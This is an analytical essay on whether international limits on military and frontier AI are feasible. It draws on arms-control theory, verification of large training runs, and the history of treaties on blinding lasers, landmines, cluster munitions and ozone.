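Even without an outside dispute, rivals may refuse the inspections that an arms limit needs, because inspections that would catch cheating may also show an enemy how to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. Rivals could in principle settle their disputes on the same terms with smaller forces on both sides, yet the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output.

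### How inspections can rule out an agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain repeatedly over something both want, such as territory. One, the arming state, can build weapons in secret. In each period the other, the monitoring state, either makes an offer or turns to a costly response such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret weapons programme, which may not succeed in that period. The monitoring state sometimes detects the programme, more often if it has inspectors in the country.

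Without an agreement the arming state builds weapons, because greater strength would bring it better offers later. An agreement saves both states the cost of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can pass on some of the saving as a reward for compliance. An agreement without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, k is its cost, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ is the discount factor, as before. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

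Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that conflict would destroy 2 units of value. Arming successfully would leave the arming state 5 units better off than conflict would, and each attempt would use up 0.2 units. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the agreement can hold as long as the monitoring state would detect at least 24% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, it would have to detect about 48%.

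Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites can meet it more easily for warships, which are large and look different from merchant ships, than for cyber weapons. Where spies and satellites can't meet it, inspectors might. But inspectors may learn so much about the arming state's defences that the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal that much.

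In the same example, suppose the monitoring state could expect 5 units from a conflict if it had no inspectors. If each attempt to build the weapon has a 20% chance of success, the agreement can hold only if inspections raise that figure to no more than about 6.2. With a 30% chance, the limit is about 5.7, because the monitoring state must also offer its rival enough to stop it from expelling the inspectors and arming. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs closer inspection, but inspectors can reveal less without undermining the agreement.

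In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could always find an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how little they trusted each other. The model also implies that refusing to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. In the proofs, a state with no agreement keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even though everyone already knows it is arming.

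Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of land and air forces, but Britain resisted them because they might expose its weaknesses. The great powers could agree to limit battleships because their spies could count them.

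The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The inspection problem was severe in only some of the negotiations, so it did not cause all of that spending. Their theory also has trouble explaining the Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed with no inspectors and little ability to detect cheating from outside. The theory can explain this only if governments in 1972 saw little to gain from cheating, but the Soviet Union evidently saw a good deal to gain.

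### Telling weapons from civilian technology

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on how closely a weapon resembles civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites, and satellites had improved. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments signed the SALT agreements.

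Inspections reveal more about unrelated activities when armies and businesses use the technology widely. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access to tell which it is making. But these plants are separate from most other military and commercial activity, so a visit reveals little about tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why many governments accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

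The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. All three attempts failed, although the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By then both armed forces also relied on satellites for intelligence and navigation, so inspections would have exposed far more than the banned weapons.

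AI has both problems. Military and civilian systems can run similar software on the same chips, and a growing share of the economy uses them. To check what a system can do, inspectors might have to examine software that also contains military or commercial secrets. Rules about visible conduct, such as how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, avoid much of this difficulty, but other states could detect a violation only after it happened.

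### What states are willing to give up

Inspections matter only if governments want a limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit's success depends on how desirable and feasible it is. They judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether states can define the limit clearly, comply with it, verify each other's compliance and include all the countries that matter.

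Military value usually matters most in whether a weapons limit succeeds. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states keep them because no other weapon can do the same thing. Gas has some value because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks and protective suits, but most armies have given it up, partly because they fear an enemy would retaliate with gas. The ban on gas is also simple, whereas early twentieth-century rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime because they proved so hard to follow.

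Horribleness is the weakest part of this explanation because it is hard to measure before a ban exists. Scharre and Lamberth concede that how states come to see some weapons as inhumane is not always logical, and that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. If the main evidence that people find a weapon horrible is that states banned it, we can't use horribleness to predict the next ban.

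A limit can also change which side is stronger. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, studied 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces since 1918 and found that only seven altered the existing balance or front line. Lippert expected the stronger side to accept a relative cut if it saw the region as calm, thought the military balance was unstable and struggled to pay for its superiority. That expectation held in four of the seven cases. In the other three, the stronger side probably made concessions because the agreement didn't affect its most important forces. If rivals treat AI the same way, the United States would find it easier to accept a limit that preserved its lead than one that let China catch up.

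### Five limits compared

The scores below are rough judgements. A limit is easier to agree on when the scores for military value and civilian use are low, few states have the capability, and the scores for defining and verifying the limit are high.

| Limit | Military value given up | Ease of defining the limit | Ease of verification | Capable states | Civilian use of the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
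| Ban on blinding lasers | Low | High | Medium | Many | High |
| Ban on chemical weapons | Medium | High | Medium | Many | High |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | High | Low | Low | Many | High |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Low | Medium | Low | Few | Low |
| Limits on training frontier AI | High | Medium | Medium, but falling | Few | High |

Armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers, because they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily or use ordinary weapons. The ban is easy to define because it covers lasers designed to blind permanently, whatever their technical details. It has no inspectors, and a government could develop the weapon secretly, but wide use would be hard to hide because many soldiers would have the same unusual injury. Surgeons and manufacturers use lasers every day, which the ban allows, so any industrial country could probably build a blinding laser.

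Chemical weapons have a medium military value for the reasons already given. "No gas" is a clear rule, although police may use tear gas on rioters while soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Inspectors can check declared stocks and factories, but a small production line is easy to hide in a large chemical industry. Many countries have such an industry, and it supplies much of the civilian economy.

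Autonomous weapons have high military value partly because a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is still useful when an enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can launch many of them. A limit on these weapons is hard to define, as shipboard missile defences show. Verifying it is even harder, because a missile with targeting software can look identical to one without it, and a government could install new software as soon as inspectors left. Many states could build such weapons from commercial drones and cameras, and the software for navigation and recognising objects has many civilian uses.

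Governments give up little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. The main military argument for automation is that it would guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. The rule that a person must decide is simple, but that person might have only minutes to act on a warning produced by AI, so the score for definition is medium. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe how a state uses AI in nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and launch systems have no civilian use.

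Frontier AI could be very valuable to armed forces, for example in cyber operations and weapons design, though nobody knows how valuable. A treaty can limit the number of calculations used in training, but that number only roughly indicates how dangerous the resulting system will be. Few states have the companies and chips to train such systems. The models have civilian uses in almost every kind of office work. Verification gets a medium score because large training runs need large buildings, but the size of training run that matters is falling.

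### Are autonomous weapons the easiest case?

Autonomous weapons score unfavourably in every column, so by these scores they are the hardest of the five to limit. Aguirre called them the easiest win, citing researchers' opposition and public unease. Both are evidence about horribleness, which the table leaves out. Such feelings can matter, as public anger over fallout did in 1963. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth built on, called public opinion "far from decisive" in whether a weapons ban succeeds.

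Aguirre's point that few manufacturers were yet profiting from the weapons was stronger, because states give up a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it. Much of that advantage has since disappeared. In Ukraine, both sides use huge numbers of drones and have fitted some with software that completes an attack after the pilot loses the signal.

A broader version of the limit might be easier to verify. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not software chooses their targets. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. But armies would have to give up their remotely piloted drones too, and few would accept that now. They would give up less under a ban on drones that choose human targets for themselves,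 but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether they were complying.

Human control of nuclear launch was easier to agree on, and Xi and Biden affirmed it in 2024 without any inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that would gain little from cheating needs little monitoring.

The lack of a treaty on such a hard case is weak evidence against a wider agreement, and how much it matters depends on what prevents the treaty. Military value and civilian use would also make frontier AI harder to limit, so a failure for those reasons would suggest that such a limit is less likely. If the talks fail because dozens of countries can make the weapons, or because nobody can inspect their software, the failure is much weaker evidence about a limit on large training runs.

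### Finding and checking large training runs

A treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people do not yet understand the dangers well enough to do that, so the practical aim is to check that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Computers too weak to be useful in such runs can be exempted, so most owners would not need to be inspected.

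New AI chips are easier to track because few companies can supply them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. They also think inspectors could control the chips they know about, if necessary by shutting down a whole data centre. Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

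The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and the equivalent of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

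*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly estimates that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000.

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. The lowest ceiling is 10²⁴, in the draft superintelligence treaty, and the highest is 10²⁷, which Aguirre is among those to have proposed. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden data centre would reach these ceilings in roughly the following times:

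| H100-equivalents | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Inspectors could enforce the higher ceiling by finding only the largest sites, but to enforce the lower one they would have to find sites that look like ordinary buildings. Even the higher ceiling may become harder to enforce, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train now would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years, so the treaty would have to keep lowering its ceiling. Deliberate concealment makes enforcement harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot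 rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

At known sites, inspectors face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the chips may be running a company's most valuable software or a military project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some outside them and some that depend on staff. They include network taps, re-runs of part of the declared work and whistleblower programmes. Engineers hope that some of these methods will confirm compliance while revealing little else. Methods that did so would remove the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model, but important technical problems are still unsolved. A simpler option is to confirm that the chips are switched off, which reveals nothing about the software but prevents the owner from using them.

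That cost is the main reason a limit on frontier AI could be harder to reach than a limit on weapons. Chemical companies lost little business when armies destroyed their stocks of gas. A training limit would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies, and governments expect their industry to bring both economic growth and military strength. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess commercial or legal objections, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their work supports the claim that a high ceiling is technically enforceable today, but it offers much less evidence on whether governments would agree to one.

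### When a limit should end

Governments and companies might accept such a sacrifice more readily if the limit were temporary. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training signed by China and the members of NATO, and asks when they should relax it. The cap would be meant to hold back development until the world is prepared for AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. None of the earlier treaties that Finke reviewed, including START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, specified how its parties would know that it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending the agreement mainly covered how a dissatisfied party could leave.

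Finke wants the condition for relaxing the cap to reflect the real level of risk, be easy to confirm, leave governments some freedom and, if possible, have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to confirm but has no connection with whether AI has become safer. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not want to be bound by its judgement.

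Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

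These terms would make the agreement easier to sign but easier to escape. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke also assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments with that fear would already want some kind of limit, so the proposal is useful for designing an agreement but not for estimating how likely one is.

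### What nuclear history can teach

Much of the research on AI agreements borrows from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and found that verification was a dominant concern. Several compare controlling chips with controlling uranium, but chips give off no radiation to detect. Someone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy the model without repeating the training. Private companies lead AI development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given governments a shared view of the danger.

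Hatz also describes research by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. They found that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. China might object in the same way to an AI limit that preserved the American lead, which is the kind Washington would accept most easily.

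Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, helps people avoid past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But the review excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or make recommendations for AI, so scholars who see no value in the comparison were less likely to be included. The comparison's usefulness also doesn't predict whether governments will reach an agreement, since it can improve the design of an AI treaty without making them more willing to sign one.

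### From Montreal to Kyoto

Environmental diplomats have already tried to repeat a narrow success on a wider problem. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Finke notes that they were too uncertain to commit to specific measures and promised research instead. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments phased them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

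Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The gases were a small part of any economy. American officials expected the benefits to their own country, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries more time to comply.

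Negotiators used a similar design for climate change, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and adding binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industrialised countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. But most carbon dioxide emissions came from the coal, oil and gas that powered their economies, and these fuels had no cheap replacement. Each country would also pay for its own cuts while sharing the benefits with everyone else.

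In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. By 2012 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher than in 1990.

Few of the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded applied to carbon dioxide, so a forecaster in 1990 who examined them would have been more cautious about predicting broader cooperation on the atmosphere than one who considered only its success. Frontier AI has few producers, as the chemicals limited by Montreal did, but the economic cost of limiting it would be closer to that of the Kyoto Protocol, and AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell.

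The Montreal Protocol's success did extend to a problem more like that of CFCs. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. As with CFCs, a few companies made most HFCs and had alternatives to offer. In 2016, the parties to the protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs.

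## How voting rules and the choice of forum affect the result

Limits on the same weapon can fail in one forum and succeed in another. In autumn 1995, members of the CCW tried to tighten its rules on landmines and could not agree. Two years later, most of the world's governments banned anti-personnel mines altogether in a treaty they negotiated outside the UN. Mines were about as useful to armies in 1997 as in 1995. The main difference was who took part and how they made decisions.

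The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. This was still the rule in November 2026, when its members left the legal form of any instrument on autonomous weapons undecided. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on those weapons, quotes a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A new protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that dislikes one could let it pass and then not ratify it. Governments block protocols anyway, because a protocol can change which weapons other countries regard as acceptable.

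### Blinding lasers and mines under consensus

Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, traces the laser ban to 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of laser weapons against people illegal. A few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied the injuries that battlefield lasers would cause, partly to answer governments that thought it better to blind a soldier than to kill one.

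In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers outright. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and an American rifle-mounted laser was about to go into production. These products convinced indifferent governments that the danger was real. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the defence secretary to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the CCW's review conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon renounced lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and backed a treaty. This reversed a policy that had allowed laser weapons for 22 years (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

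The conference spent only four half-days on lasers. A few of the states most concerned worked out the central wording and presented it as the only version possible. The protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently, but armies may still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, even if this accidentally blinds someone. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate verification rules, so the protocol lets states make and store the weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2014) thinks many major military powers could accept the ban because it covered only weapons aimed at people.

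The states that could have blocked the protocol were giving up very little. Human Rights Watch noted at the time that nearly every government that spoke publicly about lasers denied having or developing any meant mainly to blind. It also suspected the Pentagon of wording its new policy to spare every existing American programme. That was too pessimistic, because the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser while the conference was still meeting.

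The laser ban is a popular precedent for autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) concludes from it that states should ban a weapon early, before armies depend on it, and define the ban precisely. But the ban did not lead to a series of similar ones. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* calls it a major exception, since most weapons bans came only after states had seen what the weapons did in war. The CCW has added only one protocol on a new subject since the laser ban, a 2003 agreement on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which bans no weapon.

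The conditions that produced the laser ban were particular to lasers. Negotiators could separate one repellent use from the many ordinary ones, no army relied on that use, and the main opponent changed its mind before the talks began. These conditions did not help with the next weapon, or even with landmines, the conference's main subject, on which talks broke down in the same weeks.

CCW members adopted new rules on mines in 1996. These required armies to make anti-personnel mines detectable, and either to mark and guard their minefields or to use self-destructing mines. Armies could keep using these mines, although many governments already wanted a complete ban. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, later said that the consensus rule had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members".

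### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

In October 1996, 75 governments that favoured a ban on mines met in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Axworthy invited them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Governments discussed drafts in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, then negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997. In December, 121 states signed it.

To take a full part in the final talks, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a ban on mines that year. Other states could attend only as observers. Delegates could therefore spend their time on the details of the ban instead of arguing about whether to have one. They could also change the draft by a two-thirds vote. They never held such a vote, but because one was possible, a government could not win better terms by threatening to block the treaty.

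In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for one region, looser definitions and the right to make reservations. It could have blocked a treaty without these terms in the CCW, but in Oslo it failed to get them and did not join. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations that had been the first to call for a ban, attended throughout and lobbied against the American proposals.

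Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. When the CCW's 2006 review conference would not open negotiations on them, Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own. In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

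| | Anti-personnel mines (Ottawa) | Cluster munitions (Oslo) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preceding failure in the CCW | Rules of 1996 that fell short of a ban | No agreement in 2006 to negotiate |
| Declared goal | A complete ban | A ban, with duties to clear land and help victims |
| Deadline | End of 1997 | End of 2008 |
| Condition for joining the final talks | Signing the Brussels Declaration | Endorsing the Wellington Declaration |
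| Rule for decisions on substance | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, never used |
| Leading campaign network | International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Cluster Munition Coalition |
| Members | 166 before the withdrawals described below | 112 in September 2026 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

The organisers of the second process also wrote the drafts themselves and did not use the UN practice of listing every rival wording in brackets, which had encouraged long arguments. People injured by cluster munitions and mines spoke at the conferences. Campaigners had nearly the same standing as governments, except that they could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty.

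This is good evidence of spillover, because Norway, Austria, Ireland and Mexico helped lead both processes and deliberately reused a procedure that had worked. Austria, Ireland and Mexico then helped lead the talks on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The UN General Assembly convened those talks, and states again used a two-thirds rule, this time adopting the text with one vote against. But the experience spread only among governments that already wanted such bans, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

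All three are coalition treaties, which willing states negotiate without the consent of the main military powers. If enough states are willing, they can conclude one on almost any weapon, so its adoption is very weak evidence about the powers that stayed away.

### The cluster-munitions protocol of 2011

The Oslo Process also changed what happened in the CCW. The United States had opposed negotiating there on cluster munitions but reversed its position in 2007 in response to Norway's initiative, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. By the November 2011 review conference, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, though states could have postponed some of the restrictions for 12 years.

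The United States strongly supported the draft, and Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reported that China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea supported it at least tacitly. More than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties opposed it, and most of the leading opponents had signed the 2008 ban. They did not want to authorise weapons they had just prohibited. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011), they also feared setting a precedent, because states had never adopted a weaker agreement on a subject that a stronger one already covered.

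Supporters of the ban did not all agree. Germany and Australia were willing to work with the draft. The Irish government told parliament that it saw value in binding states not ready to join the 2008 treaty, provided the protocol was compatible with that treaty (Oireachtas, 2012).

The governments most opposed to cluster munitions blocked a CCW agreement to limit them, although most of the large producers wanted it. Consensus might have failed anyway, because Pakistan objected to the agreement's 1980 cut-off as arbitrary and discriminatory. A forecaster who knew only that the CCW had failed to limit the weapon would probably have blamed the producers.

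The lost agreement was also fairly shallow. The United States said it would have had to give up more than two million old weapons, but a diplomat from the other side doubted that anyone still intended to use them. American policy already met most of the draft's requirements. The protocol might have mattered more later. American policy included a promise to stop using cluster munitions with high failure rates after 2018, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017, which would have been harder to do if the deadline had been a treaty obligation.

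The 2008 ban therefore gave the United States a reason to seek an agreement that included the main producers, but it also gave more than 50 governments a reason to refuse one.

### What changed for countries outside the treaties

Members of the mine treaty had destroyed over 55 million anti-personnel mines by 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by the campaign against mines. Members of the cluster treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and no member is confirmed to have used them after joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The evidence on non-members is more mixed.

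Few non-members have recently used anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. Landmine Monitor listed Russia and Myanmar as using anti-personnel mines extensively between mid-2024 and October 2025, and cited reports that Iran and North Korea had laid them along their borders. Mines Action Canada named Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users of cluster munitions. Most non-members were not fighting a war in which they would have wanted these weapons, so the small number of users does not prove that a stigma restrained the rest.

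Production has fallen further for mines than for cluster munitions. Twelve non-members still make mines or have not ruled out making them, but only four appear to be actively producing or developing them. For cluster munitions, 18 countries are in the same category, and there is evidence of new production in nine. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but Israel later resumed production under a contract with the US Department of Defense.

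Campaigners' strongest claim is about exports. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the mine treaty with a "virtual end to transfers". But the United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause that decision. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. It had also announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions there since July 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

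The treaties may have discouraged non-members from using the weapons in peacetime but had much less effect once a war made the weapons useful. Alternatively, the treaties may have had no effect outside their membership, and demand for the weapons may have fallen after the Cold War and risen again after 2022 for other reasons. Counting users and producers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

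US behaviour is better evidence that coalition treaties affect countries that do not join them. The United States tried to weaken the mine treaty from inside the talks, and it spent four years seeking a milder alternative to the cluster treaty. A government would have little reason to do either if it expected to ignore the result without consequences.

### The withdrawals of 2025

In September 2024 Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the cluster treaty, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first country to do so. The ICRC said that no state had ever renounced a global humanitarian treaty before, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. Finland announced two weeks later that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states completed their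 withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

UN News (2025) reported that all five governments said Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had transformed their security. Their countries border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. They had accepted a limit that their most likely enemy had not, and the war made that limit look much riskier.

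The war is enough to explain all six exits by the five neighbouring countries, though Lithuania's exit from the cluster treaty, the first of the six, may have made the others somewhat easier. The dates fit that idea, and Lithuania showed that a government could leave a humanitarian treaty and suffer little more than criticism. But neighbours who feared the same invasion might well have acted together without an example. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster treaty, so only countries elsewhere could have copied Lithuania by leaving it, and none had done so by September 2026. Six exits are too few for a statistical test.

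Norway complicates the explanation based on Russia because it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet has stayed in both treaties. The threat seems to have mattered less to a government that had led the campaign for the bans than to Finland and Poland, which joined the mine treaty only in 2012.

### The case for and against coalition treaties

Supporters say that coalition treaties set standards that spread. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the campaign's biggest accomplishment was the cluster munitions convention and the stigma it attached to the weapons. Supporters also reject the charge that only countries with nothing to lose took part. By Human Rights Watch's count, more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of those that had made or used them. Britain, France and Germany gave up large stocks. Finland and Poland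 joined the mine treaty late, which shows that a standard can eventually draw in reluctant states.

Critics reply that coalition treaties bind only states that give up little by accepting the limit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objects that the cluster treaty bans newer weapons that are more accurate and reliable than older ones, and argues that the CCW could have produced a protocol acceptable to the United States. The head of the American delegation in 2011 called the CCW draft "the only chance" of binding the major users and producers.

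The withdrawals support the critics' claim that members gave up little by joining. Britain, France and Germany gave up their cluster munitions when few people expected a major land war in Europe, and when that expectation changed, some of the most exposed members left the mine treaty. The cluster treaty is also growing more slowly, according to a paper for its own 2026 review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). But the critics' alternative was weak too, because the agreement that the main producers were willing to sign in 2011 would have required little of them. The two voting rules gave governments a choice between a strict limit without those producers and a weak one with them.

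### What a blocked consensus reveals

Failure under a consensus rule is weak evidence about what most governments want. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the CCW's 128 parties decides independently and has a 90% chance of accepting a text. The chance that all of them accept is about 1 in 700,000. If each had a 50% chance, it would be even smaller. Because failure is almost certain in both cases, the likelihood ratio is very close to 1, and failure is almost no evidence of which level of support is the true one. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would almost certainly pass at 90% and fail at 50%. Real governments influence one another, but failure under a consensus rule still does little to distinguish broad support from narrow support.

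The failure is stronger evidence about the states that objected. An open objection shows that a government preferred no agreement to that text in that forum, and was willing to take the blame. The opponents of the 2011 protocol show that such a government would not necessarily reject every limit. Governments that stayed silent did not necessarily support the text, since they may have let another government object for them.

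How much such an objection matters for a wider AI agreement depends on whether that agreement needs the objecting government. A cap on training frontier AI would need the United States and China, because most of the companies and computing power are there. If either refused any binding limit on autonomous weapons because it wanted no restriction on its military use of software, that would be a bad sign for the cap. Russia trains far fewer advanced models, so a Russian veto in the CCW would be much weaker evidence about the cap's prospects. But for an agreement on how armies may use AI in war, Russia would matter as much as the other two.

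Some AI rules would need none of the three at first. A group of countries with large markets could set safety requirements for any model that companies sell there, including American and Chinese ones. The few countries that supply the most advanced chips and the machines for making them could also restrict what non-members can build, at least until the non-members developed their own. The coalition against landmines had no such power over outsiders, because almost any country can make a mine.

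## The negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following spring. Thirteen years later they still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, although many more governments now want one. The votes, drafts and statements from those years make it possible to compare several explanations for the failure.

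### The first ten years

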